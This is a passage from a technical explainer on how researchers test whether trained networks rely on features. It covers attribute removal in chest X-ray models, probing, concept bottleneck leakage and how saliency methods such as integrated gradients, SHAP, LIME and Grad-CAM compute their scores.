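Retraining 125 networks is expensive, and often impossible for a foundation model that someone else built. A cheaper approach is to subtract the attribute from the frozen representation. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, did this for 24 attributes, ten X-ray findings and six models, using 230,697 images from one Boston hospital. For each attribute, they fitted a linear regression that predicts the representation *x* from the attribute *a*, and subtracted the prediction:

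*x*′ = *x* − (the part of *x* predicted from *a*)

They then trained a new linear classifier for the finding on *x*′ and recorded how far its AUROC fell below that of a classifier trained on *x*.

An attribute's linear probe score was a poor predictor of how much removing that attribute lowered performance. Sex had the highest probe score, 0.942, but removing it lowered performance by less than 0.001. Race scored 0.83, and removing it lowered performance by 0.0015. Heart failure scored only 0.774, yet removing it caused the largest drop, 0.018. The strength of the statistical link between attribute and finding in the patient records explained about half of the variation in these drops. For the yes-or-no attributes, adding the probe score explained only another 0.6 percent.

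The drops in accuracy are still associational evidence, as Kim and colleagues stress. Suppose a classifier detects enlarged hearts purely from the width of the heart. Heart failure tends to widen the heart, so subtracting everything that heart failure predicts also subtracts some of the width, and accuracy falls even though the classifier never used heart failure as a separate fact. The definition of reliance requires changing the patient's heart failure while keeping the rest of the X-ray the same, and the subtraction doesn't do that.

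A near-zero drop in performance is also ambiguous, because the researchers trained a new classifier after each removal. The old classifier may have relied on sex and the new one on a substitute that works equally well. The subtraction also removes only what a linear method can find. After sex and race were removed, a small neural network could still predict sex from the representations with a score of 0.97 and race with 0.91. Kim and colleagues therefore describe their measure as one of linear use. A further check on five attributes used a nonlinear removal method, and removing sex and race again had the smallest effects.

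Subtracting the attributes also did little to improve fairness. Removing age, heart failure and atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) together lowered the average AUROC by 0.026, but the gaps between sexes and between age groups stayed about the same. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, report that erasing sex, race and age did reduce age-related gaps in underdiagnosis. The results may differ because Kim and colleagues measured how well a model ranks patients within each group, whereas Askari and Golnari measured how often it calls ill patients healthy at a fixed cut-off. If removing age shifts all older patients' scores by the same amount, it changes their underdiagnosis rate but not their ranking within the group.

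When removal lowers accuracy, it might be only because the ill patients in the sample happen to be older, or because the disease and ageing change the image in similar ways, so that removing one removes part of the other. To separate these explanations, Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, pairs each ill patient with a healthy one of similar age and, where possible, the same sex. Age can't help to predict the disease among these pairs, so any drop in accuracy that remains should come from the overlap between the disease and ageing. Sharma subtracts a baseline from each drop, measured by removing ages and sexes that have been shuffled among the patients.

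Glaucoma becomes more common with age, and Poplin and colleagues found that networks can estimate age from photographs of the eye. In PAPILA, a small glaucoma dataset whose healthy patients are younger than its ill ones, removing age and sex lowered AUROC by up to 0.09. This drop disappeared after matching on age, which left 79 pairs. In the chest X-ray data, matching on age alone left a small drop for detecting enlarged hearts, which disappeared once Sharma also matched on sex. Across all 12 combinations of model and task, no remaining drop exceeded 0.005, the smallest the test can resolve. The original drops therefore came mainly from the mix of patients in the samples. However, this too is a finding about retrained classifiers, and training does not favour a shortcut when it no longer works in the training data.

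### The same dispute in language research

Language researchers had argued about probes for several years before these medical studies. Their first concern was that a probe might learn the answer by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to identify each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the representations of the language model ELMo. As a control, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. These tags have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can only memorise them word by word.

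A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 percent on the real task and 92.8 percent on the random one, while a linear probe scored 97.2 and 71.2 percent. The first probe's success is weak evidence about ELMo because that probe can learn almost anything from these representations. Glocker's ImageNet network similarly shows how well a probe can do when the network lacks the knowledge that the probe's success seems to reveal.

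*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the control's assumption that only the probe can learn random labels. Indeed, a representation that identifies each word already contains the information needed for the random task. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly the labels can be described using the representation, which also accounts for the effort needed to extract them. Control tasks are still used on current models, for instance in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026).

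Even a better probe shows only what a representation contains. Ravichander and colleagues' probes recovered information that the models did not need for their task, including tense and whether a sentence's subject or object was singular. In artificial tasks, their models even encoded properties that varied randomly with respect to the answer.

To test use, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed properties from the representations of BERT, a language model trained to fill in hidden words. They trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the directions it used, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until no probe did noticeably better than always guessing the commonest label. Then they passed the altered representation to BERT's own word-prediction layer, which they had not retrained. Before any removal it predicted about 94 percent of words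 correctly. These are their results when BERT could see the words it had to predict:

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions deleted | Word accuracy afterwards | Word accuracy after deleting as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (detailed) | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech (broad) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
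| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could easily tell where phrases begin and end, but removing this information did no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal. Each effect in the table has to be compared with that of random deletion. Removing grammatical relations severely lowered accuracy, but it deleted 738 of the representation's 768 directions, and deleting that many at random was nearly as damaging. The result for phrases also changed when Elazar and colleagues hid the words, as in BERT's training. Removing phrase boundaries then lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, slightly more than random deletion did.

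Deleting only the direction that the first probe found, as many researchers do, doesn't reliably show whether a network uses a fact. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows why with a representation that stores the same fact *y* twice, as (*y*, *y*). Deleting the first copy leaves (0, *y*), from which a new probe can still read the fact perfectly. If the rest of the network uses the first copy, its accuracy collapses even though the fact is still there. If it uses the second, its accuracy doesn't change, even though the network depends on the fact completely.

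Small sequence models behaved the same way. After Jiang deleted one direction, a refitted probe recovered its original accuracy in every case checked. In two pretrained models, deleting directions until no linear probe beat chance removed 71 and 89 percent of task accuracy, while deleting the same number of random directions removed under 3 percent. Some representations that had seemed irrelevant after a single deletion accounted for most of the task accuracy.

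### What a multitask design needs

If a hospital wants to know whether its effusion detector relies on signs of age, the developer should start with an age probe on the finished detector rather than a jointly trained age head. Fitting the same probe to a network not trained on X-rays, and again with the ages shuffled, shows how much of the probe's accuracy doesn't depend on what the detector learned.

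The developer can then remove age from the representation and pass the result through the original effusion head, without retraining it, because retraining could change which information the head uses. A new age head, preferably a nonlinear one, should be trained on the edited representation to confirm that the age information is gone. Removing the same number of random directions shows how much the effusion output would change after any deletion of that size. If removing age changes the output far more, the head depends on something in the representation that is correlated with age, which could still be a real sign of disease that is more common in old people.

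Separating the two requires changing age alone. The most direct way is to edit the X-ray so that the patient looks older and nothing else changes. The extra outputs can check the edit, whether or not the main head uses them. The age output should change, while the outputs for sex, heart size and other diseases should stay the same. If the effusion output also changes, the detector relies on something the edit altered. The check covers only the features that have a head, and the edited image may not resemble any real X-ray, which was also a problem with the impossible pneumonia patients.

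If no such edit is available, the developer can retrain the detector with the age head's gradient scaled up and down, as Brown and colleagues did, on datasets where the link between age and effusion is strong, weak or absent. The results would support a claim about the training method rather than about the hospital's particular detector.

The developer should first check the chosen test on data where the answer is known. *SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) ran 12 shortcut detectors on artificial representations. Three of them flagged a shortcut every time in data that contained none, and four never flagged one, however strong the planted shortcut was.

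## Can a model's answer be tied to concepts that people can name?

The tests described so far check a trained network for a feature's influence. A developer can instead build the network so that it has to compute its answer from features that people have named, usually called concepts. For a knee X-ray, these might include bone spurs and a narrowed joint space.

### Beside the answer or before it

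Suppose a multitask network grades the severity of arthritis with one head and reports a bone spur with another. If a radiologist sees that the supposed spur is an artefact and changes that output from 1 to 0, the grade stays the same, because it doesn't depend on the spur output. A concept bottleneck model puts the concepts between the image and the answer:

image *x* → concept scores *ĉ* = *g*(*x*) → answer *ŷ* = *f*(*ĉ*)

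Koh, Nguyen and colleagues built such models in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). They resized one layer of an ordinary image network to have one unit per concept, and trained each unit to match its concept's label. They used 36,369 knee X-rays, graded from 0 to 3, with ten concepts that radiologists had assessed. They also used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour.

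They trained the two parts in three ways. Independent training fits *g* to predict the concepts from images and *f* to predict the answer from the true concepts. Sequential training fits *g* first, then fits *f* to predict the answer from *g*'s scores. Joint training fits both at once by minimising the error in the answer plus λ times the error in the concepts, a sum much like the multitask loss. As λ approaches zero, the result is an ordinary network whose middle units need not match any concept.

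| Network | Typical error in knee grade | Bird species wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Multitask network | 0.425 | 16.2% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the knee task, but it did on the bird task. The multitask network was the most accurate on the bird task, although editing its concepts does not change its answer.

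Koh and colleagues simulated a radiologist's corrections by replacing predicted concepts with the recorded ones. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts lowered the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independent bottleneck did best because its *f* had learned from true concepts. But in a joint model with a λ of only 0.01, corrections made the predicted grades slightly less accurate.

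Editing a concept score directly tests whether the answer relies on it, but doesn't show what in the image the score depends on. Koh and colleagues also pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misidentified the species in 63 percent of test images, and the bottleneck models in 48 to 50 percent. The bottleneck models got about 7 percent of concepts wrong, compared with 3 percent on the original photographs, which suggests that the backgrounds affected the concept scores too.

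### A score can carry more than its name

Concept scores are usually fractions, which leaves room for extra information. Suppose that arthritis counts as severe when a patient has at least two of three signs, each present in half of all patients and independent of the others. The bottleneck has units for only two of them, bone spurs and a narrow joint. When a patient has exactly one of these, the third sign decides the answer, so the two true concepts are not enough. Joint training can solve this by hiding the third sign in the spur score. In this example, *f* adds the two scores and answers "severe" if the sum is above 1:

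| Bone spur | Narrow joint | Third sign | Spur score | Narrowing score | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 | Severe |
| Yes | No | No | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 | Not severe |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 | Severe |
| No | Yes | No | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | Not severe |

Patients with both named signs score at least 1.5 and patients with neither score at most 0.5, so every answer is right. Every concept is also right if a score above one half means "yes". But the difference between 0.9 and 0.7 has nothing to do with bone spurs. If a doctor confirms the second-row patient's spur by setting its score to 1, the sum rises to 1.2 and the answer becomes wrong.

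This is called leakage. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a joint bottleneck on an artificial problem with the same structure. The two true concepts gave a ranking score of 0.875, but the bottleneck's two concept scores gave 0.999.

Leakage also occurs when the concept scores are trained without reference to the final task. Mahinpei and colleagues took handwritten digits, removed all the fours and fives, and used "is a four" and "is a five" as the only concepts. Both are false for every remaining digit, so they can't help to tell odd digits from even ones. A sequential bottleneck still told them apart with 69 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The score for "four" depends on how far an image lies from the network's boundary between fours and other digits, so it varies with the digit's shape,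 and *f* can use that variation.

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained bottlenecks on the knee X-rays with a single concept each. Predicting the grade from the concept's true value gave errors between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The joint bottlenecks had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50, close to their 0.42 with all ten concepts. The single number labelled with one concept's name must therefore have carried much of the network's information about the grade.

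Margeloiu and colleagues also made saliency maps for the bird concepts. The maps for wing pattern covered the whole bird, and those for leg colour missed the leg. The researchers acknowledge that the problem may lie in the saliency methods. The labels may also explain the result. Koh and colleagues had given all birds of a species the same attributes, so any feature that identifies the species also predicts its leg colour.

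### Repairs and their costs

The simplest fix is to round each score to 0 or 1 before it reaches *f*. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports that this brought accuracy back to about 50 percent on artificial data whose concepts were useless for the task. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, regard rounded, independently trained bottlenecks as free of leakage by definition. Mahinpei and colleagues are less confident, because even a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured a good deal about the digit images. They disagree partly because Parisini and colleagues compare each score with its own true concept, while Mahinpei and colleagues consider what all the scores reveal together.

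Mahinpei and colleagues tried two other repairs. They added a spare unit for the missing concept, but it did not reliably learn that concept and sometimes picked up information about the named ones. They also trained the concept representations to be uncorrelated, but each concept could still be predicted from the others' representations, so the representations were not independent.

To measure leakage, Parisini and colleagues calculate how much more a score reveals about the answer than the true concept does:

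leakage = [*I*(score; answer) − *I*(true concept; answer)] ÷ *H*(answer)

*I* is the information that two quantities share, *H* is the uncertainty about the answer, and negative results count as zero. In the arthritis example, *H* is one bit. The true spur concept shares 0.19 bits with the answer and the spur score shares 0.50, so the leakage is 0.31. The narrowing score has no leakage.

Leakage may not show up at all in ordinary accuracy figures. Parisini and colleagues trained two bottleneck models on artificial images of shapes, and both got every concept and every answer right. When they replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, one model still got every answer right, but the other's accuracy fell by 67 percentage points. Across eight datasets, the correlation between the leakage measure and this kind of drop in accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

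They found more leakage when concepts were missing or λ was small. A linear *f*, which developers often choose because people can read its weights, also increased leakage in seven of nine comparisons where the true relationship was not linear.

A low leakage score doesn't show that the answer depends on the concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) scored four designs on one training run each. One of them, ECBM, had almost no measured leakage because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts.

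Preventing leakage can lower accuracy. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) reports results for bird classifiers trained with only 22 concepts. An independent bottleneck identified species with 47.6 percent accuracy, while a hybrid with 500 additional unnamed units reached 73.3 percent. The hybrid's training penalised wrong answers after all the concepts had been set to their true values, and correcting its concepts improved its accuracy.

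Espinosa Zarlenga calls such leakage benign and points out that the two models use the named concepts similarly. For a given species, an average of 4.3 of the five units with the largest weights were the same in both models, compared with 4.45 for two independent bottlenecks trained from different starting points. But this comparison covers only the largest weights, and 500 smaller ones can add up to a large effect. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the concepts explain the answer only partially, but prefers this to a much less accurate model. Parisini and colleagues conclude the opposite for high-risk uses, arguing that a task is unsuitable for this approach if the available concepts can't predict the answer well.

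Correcting concepts can also do harm when the leakage appears benign. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, which Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) prove that a model can come arbitrarily close to meeting the proposed conditions for benign leakage while corrections increase its error by any amount. The proof does not show how common such cases are. In experiments, the penalty on fully corrected concepts did not reliably protect a user who corrects only some of them, like the doctor in the arthritis example. Adding a penalty for each individual correction that increases the error reduced the harm substantially.

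Labelling concepts also takes work. Some newer bottlenecks use a language model to propose the concepts and CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a phrase, to label them. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) notes that these labels are only as reliable as CLIP, and Parisini and colleagues expect such models to leak in much the same way as sequential bottlenecks.

### Finding a concept in a finished network

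Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, look for concepts in a network that somebody has already trained, sometimes with only 30 example pictures. To test whether stripes matter for recognising zebras, they run striped pictures and random pictures through the network and record the activations in one layer. They fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets. The direction at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the striped pictures, is the concept activation vector *v*. For each zebra photograph, they then calculate how fast the zebra score *f* rises as the activations *h* move in that direction:

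*S* = (∂*f*/∂*h*₁)*v*₁ + (∂*f*/∂*h*₂)*v*₂ + …

The classifier by itself is a probe. The derivative then tests whether the output responds to the direction the probe found. If *f* is a weighted sum of the activations, *S* is the same calculation used in the previous section to compare the weights of the two heads.

The final score is the share of zebra photographs for which *S* is positive. Any set of pictures yields some direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with different random pictures, typically 500 times. They keep a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5. This test ruled out dots, which had a misleadingly high score for zebras.

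They tested the method on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them. They trained four networks with captions of varying reliability, then used each network's accuracy on photographs without captions as a rough measure of how much it relied on the picture. The concept scores agreed with this measure. For cabs, the picture mattered more than the caption in all four networks, while for cucumbers the picture's importance grew as the captions became less reliable.

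The score still has weaknesses as evidence of reliance. It depends only on the sign of *S*, so a tiny positive effect in every zebra photograph gives a score of 1, while a large positive effect in 60 percent of them gives 0.6. The direction also captures whatever distinguishes the example pictures. When Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by their similarity to "CEO", pinstripes came first, a result the researchers link to ties and suits.

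The fitted direction may also differ from the direction in which the activations move when the concept changes. In the two-unit network of the previous section, *S* for age would be zero, even though ageing changed the main answer. Koh and colleagues similarly object that even if a combination of units predicts a concept well, it is unclear how to change the activations so that only that concept changes.

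### Explanations learned from people

Other networks learn to output an explanation with the answer. Codella, Hind and colleagues (2019), in *Teaching AI to Explain its Decisions Using Embeddings and Multi-Task Learning*, train on examples that each come with an answer and a human explanation. They train one of their networks, a multitask network, to minimise the answer's error plus λ times the explanation's error.

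For photographs of skin lesions, the answer was melanoma or one of two other diagnoses, and the explanation was one of 47 groups into which a non-expert had sorted the images.

The second term of this loss compares the network's explanation with the person's, but neither term measures whether the explanation describes how the network reached its diagnosis. A network could diagnose melanoma from a ruler lying beside the lesion, use other units to name the right group, and have no error on either term. Codella and colleagues grade the explanations by how well they match the human ones, which measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. Each group also belonged to only one diagnosis, so agreement between the two outputs is weak evidence of a link, as it was for the tree genera and forest types.

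Belém, Balayan and colleagues (2021), in *Weakly Supervised Multi-Task Learning for Concept-Based Explainability*, recognised that a network with parallel heads can make decisions that don't depend on its explanations. Their network for detecting payment fraud therefore computes its decision from scores for 14 concepts, such as "suspicious customer". People had labelled the concepts for only about 1,300 payments, so the researchers used existing fraud rules to label millions more. For example, if a customer had tried several cards in a week, the payment was labelled "suspicious customer" and "suspicious payment". Because the concept scores are fractions trained jointly with the decision, they can still leak information beyond the concepts they are named after. Belém and colleagues measured how much fraud the network caught and how well its concepts matched the labels, but neither measure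 would reveal this leakage.

*Where is the Model Looking At?* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) combines the two designs. Its classifier adds a prediction made directly from the image to one that also uses attributes such as "yellow throat", then lists the three attributes with the most influence. It would list three attributes even if the direct prediction had determined the answer.

The penalties that Espinosa Zarlenga and Verghese and colleagues use come closer to making an explanation true, because they involve changing the concepts during training and checking the effect on the answer. The network learns to respond correctly to its named concepts, but it can still rely on other things.

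## How is a saliency map computed, and what does each kind measure?

A saliency map scores every pixel or patch of one input for its part in one output. Testing a network for stripes requires someone to think of stripes and collect pictures of them first, but a saliency map can highlight a ruler beside a skin lesion even if nobody thought to check for one. A pixel's part in an output can mean several things, and the methods differ in which of them they calculate.

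### Two interchangeable signs

A function of two inputs is enough to show the differences:

*f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = min(1, *x*₁ + *x*₂)

Suppose the two inputs are spots on an X-ray, each with a value of 0 if the spot is clear and 1 if it shows a fully visible sign of disease. Either sign alone raises the score to its maximum of 1, so the second adds nothing. The patient has both signs, so the inputs are (1, 1).

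*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a small network of this kind to show how attribution methods can go wrong. The network has one hidden unit, *h* = max(0, 1 − *x*₁ − *x*₂), and its output is 1 − *h*. The hidden unit is a ReLU, which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. ReLUs are very common in image networks. For this patient, 1 − *x*₁ − *x*₂ is −1, so the unit outputs zero.

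### Sensitivity to small changes

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, scored pixels by the gradient of a class's score *S*. A colour pixel has three values, and they kept the largest gradient, ignoring its sign:

score of a pixel = max over its three colours of |∂*S*/∂*x*|

A high score for a pixel means that a small change to it would change the class score a lot. The calculation takes a single backward pass through the layers, from output to input, as in training.

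For the patient, both gradients are 0, because the sum is 2 and a slight change to either sign leaves the sum above 1. The gradients are correct for slight changes, but they don't help a doctor who wants to know why the score is 1 rather than 0. If both signs were faint, at (0.2, 0.2), both gradients would be 1. Researchers call this problem saturation, meaning that the evidence is so strong that the output has stopped responding to it.

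Gradient maps of real photographs also look noisy. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, altered a photograph too slightly for a person to notice. The network still classified it correctly, but the gradients for a single pixel fluctuated sharply. Their remedy is to add random noise to *n* copies of the image and average the resulting maps:

smoothed map = (1/*n*) × [map(*x* + noise₁) + … + map(*x* + noise*ₙ*)]

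Noise of 10 to 20 percent of the range of pixel values worked best, and using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. But SmoothGrad doesn't help when the flat region is much wider than the noise. With 20 percent noise, only about one copy in 5,000 would bring the sum of the patient's two signs below 1, so both signs would still score almost 0.

Smilkov and colleagues compared maps by eye, including those for a random sample of 200 images, so their results are evidence that the maps are plausible rather than faithful. They acknowledge that the scattered pixels in a noisy map might be central to the network's decision, in which case smoothing would hide them. *AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that the noise also pushes some pixel values outside the permitted range, so the average includes gradients for images that can't exist. In a simple experiment, the out-of-range share reached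 12.6 percent.

### Contribution relative to a baseline

Another group of methods explains the difference between two outputs, one for the actual input *x* and one for a baseline *x*′, such as a black image. The simplest is gradient times input:

contribution of input *i* = *x*ᵢ × ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ

In a linear model, gradient × input is exactly what each input adds to the score. In a network, it uses the slope at *x* to estimate how much the output would fall if that input became zero. Its baseline is therefore zero, although the formula doesn't include one. For the patient, it gives 1 × 0 = 0 for each sign.

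Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, deal with saturation by collecting gradients on the way from the baseline to the input. Their method, integrated gradients, follows a straight line between the two, averages each input's gradient along it and multiplies the average by how far that input has moved:

contribution of input *i* = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x*′ + *α*(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ d*α*

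At the point (*α*, *α*) on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the two signs add up to 2*α*. The gradient for each sign is 1 until *α* reaches one half and 0 after that, so it averages 0.5, and each sign contributes 0.5. The contributions add up to 1, which is the difference between the outputs at the two ends of the line.

In practice, a computer replaces the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. With 20 points, the patient's contributions are 0.45 each, for a total of 0.9. With 100 points, the total is 0.98. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend comparing the total with the difference in output and adding points if the two don't match. They found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough, but used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system.

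Shrikumar and colleagues' method, DeepLIFT, needs only one backward pass. It records every unit's value for the baseline and for the actual input, then works backwards using the ratio of the differences instead of the gradient:

multiplier of a unit = change in its output ÷ change in its input

Between (0, 0) and (1, 1), the hidden unit's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0, so the multiplier is 0.5. Each sign changes the unit's input by −1, and the unit has a weight of −1 in the final output. Each sign's contribution is therefore −1 × 0.5 × −1 = 0.5.

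Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, also works backwards through the layers. It starts with the output score and divides it among the units below, in such a way that every layer's shares add up to the score, as *What is relevant in a text document?* explains. If *z*ᵢⱼ is unit *i*'s value times its weight on unit *j*, the basic rule is

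*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ *R*ⱼ × *z*ᵢⱼ ÷ (sum of all *z* going into *j*, plus a small ε)

The ε has the same sign as the sum and prevents division by zero. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, showed that in ReLU networks this rule gives the same result as gradient times input, if the sum includes the unit's constant term and ε shrinks to zero. For the patient, the hidden unit is off, so all the credit goes to the constant 1 in "1 − *h*" and both of the patient's signs score 0. Other versions of the method use different rules for some layers.

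Shapley values, an idea from game theory, avoid gradients altogether. One starts from the baseline, switches the inputs to their actual values in some order and credits each with the change it causes. If *x*₁ comes first, it gets 1 and *x*₂ gets 0. If *x*₂ comes first, the credit is reversed. Averaging over both orders gives 0.5 each. For *n* inputs, the average is

*φ*ᵢ = Σ over sets *S* without *i* of [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ *n*!] × [*f*(*S* and *i*) − *f*(*S*)]

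where *f*(*S*) is the output when only the inputs in *S* have their actual values, and the factor in front is the share of orders in which exactly those inputs come before *i*.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced the SHAP method, treats an absent feature as unknown, so *f*(*S*) is the model's average output over the people or images that match the known features. Because this average is hard to calculate, SHAP's approximations usually assume that the features are independent, and some fill in each missing feature's mean. Without the independence assumption, a feature that the model never uses can get credit, as body mass index did in Chen and colleagues' example.

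Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and Shapley values give the same result for the patient, but not for every function. Suppose the score is min(*x*₁, *x*₂), so that the disease needs both signs, and the input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients from (0, 0) gives *x*₁ the entire credit of 1, because *x*₁ is the smaller number all along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 3). DeepLIFT's basic rule does the same, whereas Shapley values split the credit equally. Shrikumar and colleagues consider it misleading to credit only one input when both are relevant, and devised a second DeepLIFT rule to avoid this. Sundararajan and colleagues think that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective".

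### The effect of removing part of the input

One can also cover part of an image and see what happens to the output. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across photographs and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position:

score of a patch = *f*(image) − *f*(image with the patch covered)

In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face changed the network's prediction to "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the most active set of units in a late layer responded to lettering on the car, but covering a wheel lowered the class probability most. The parts of an image that activate a network's units are therefore not always the parts its prediction depends on.

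This method, called occlusion, comes closest to the definition of reliance as an intervention, although grey squares may also have been absent from the training data. For the patient, covering either sign alone leaves the score at 1, so both signs get 0. The score would fall only if the square covered both at once.

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) hides many parts of the image at once. It creates a mask by drawing a small grid of random zeros and ones, enlarging it smoothly to the size of the image and shifting it by a random amount. It then darkens the image wherever the mask is low. After running the network on many masked copies of the image, it averages the masks, weighting each one by the network's output for that copy. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that, if we ignore the smoothing, a pixel's score is the average output over the masks that keep it visible.

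If the masks keep each of the patient's two signs half the time, both signs get a RISE score of 1, because one visible sign is enough for an output of 1. A third pixel with no effect on the output would still score 0.75, because at least one sign is visible in three of the four combinations. A RISE score is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other pixels.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, also hide random parts of an image, but fit a simple model to the results. Their method, LIME, divides the image into patches of similar pixels and greys out random selections of them. It then looks for a linear model *g*, using at most *K* patches, that minimises

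Σ (closeness to the original image) × (*f*(altered image) − *g*(visible patches))²

The weights of *g* are the patches' scores. Closeness falls off with distance *D* as exp(−*D*²/*σ*²), where the user chooses the width *σ*. If LIME tries each combination of the patient's two signs once and *g* includes a constant term, each sign scores *a*/(1 + *a*), where *a* = exp(−1/*σ*²). The score is 0.02 at a width of 0.5 and 0.27 at a width of 1, and it approaches 0.5 as the width grows. LIME therefore behaves like occlusion when the width is narrow and matches the Shapley values when it is wide.

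### Why correct maps can disagree

The table gives the results for the patient at (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the baseline or the value for a hidden sign.

| Method | Score of each sign | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | Response to a tiny change |
| SmoothGrad | Almost 0 | Average response near the input |
| Gradient times input | 0 | Estimated effect of setting the input to zero, from the slope at the input |
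| Layer-wise relevance propagation (basic rule) | 0 | Share of the output, divided layer by layer |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | Share of the change since the baseline, along a straight line |
| DeepLIFT | 0.5 | Share of the change since the baseline, unit by unit |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | Average effect of adding the sign, over all orders |
| Occlusion | 0 | Effect of removing one sign |
| RISE | 1 (0.75 for an irrelevant pixel) | Average output when the sign is visible |
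| LIME | 0 to 0.5 | Weight in a simple model fitted around the input |

These numbers are all calculated correctly. A doctor needs the 0 from occlusion to know whether the diagnosis would hold if one sign turned out to be a smudge, and the 0.5 to know what raised the score from 0 to 1. The 0.5 does not mean that removing one sign would halve the score. For this patient, the model relies on the pair of signs but on neither one alone. Two maps of the same photograph can therefore differ and both be faithful, so one should compare what they measure before judging the methods.

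### Coarse maps from late layers

Most of the image networks in these studies are convolutional: each layer slides small filters across the output of the layer before. Every filter produces a feature map, a grid that records how strongly its pattern appears at each place. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) introduced class activation mapping, or CAM, for networks that average each of the last feature maps *A*ᵏ over the whole image and multiply the averages by class weights *w*ₖ. Leaving out the averaging shows where the score came from:

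CAM at a position = Σₖ *w*ₖ × *A*ᵏ at that position

This works only for networks with that final step, and changing another network to fit requires retraining. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, replaced the class weights with gradients, which are available in any convolutional network:

*α*ₖ = average over all positions of ∂*S*/∂*A*ᵏ
Grad-CAM at a position = max(0, Σₖ *α*ₖ × *A*ᵏ at that position)

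Suppose one feature map responds to fur, with an *α* of 2 for the class "cat", and another responds to wheels, with an *α* of −1. A position with a fur value of 3 and a wheel value of 1 scores 6 − 1 = 5. A position with a fur value of 0 and a wheel value of 4 scores −4, which the formula turns into 0. In networks built for CAM, the two methods give the same map up to a constant factor.

Grad-CAM is close to gradient times input, applied to a late layer with the gradients averaged over the image. It therefore has the same problem with saturation if the output no longer changes with the feature maps. It also scores positions in the late layer rather than pixels, and each position depends on a wider area of the image than its cell on the map. A bright cell therefore doesn't show that the pixels directly beneath it matter.

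### Altered backward passes

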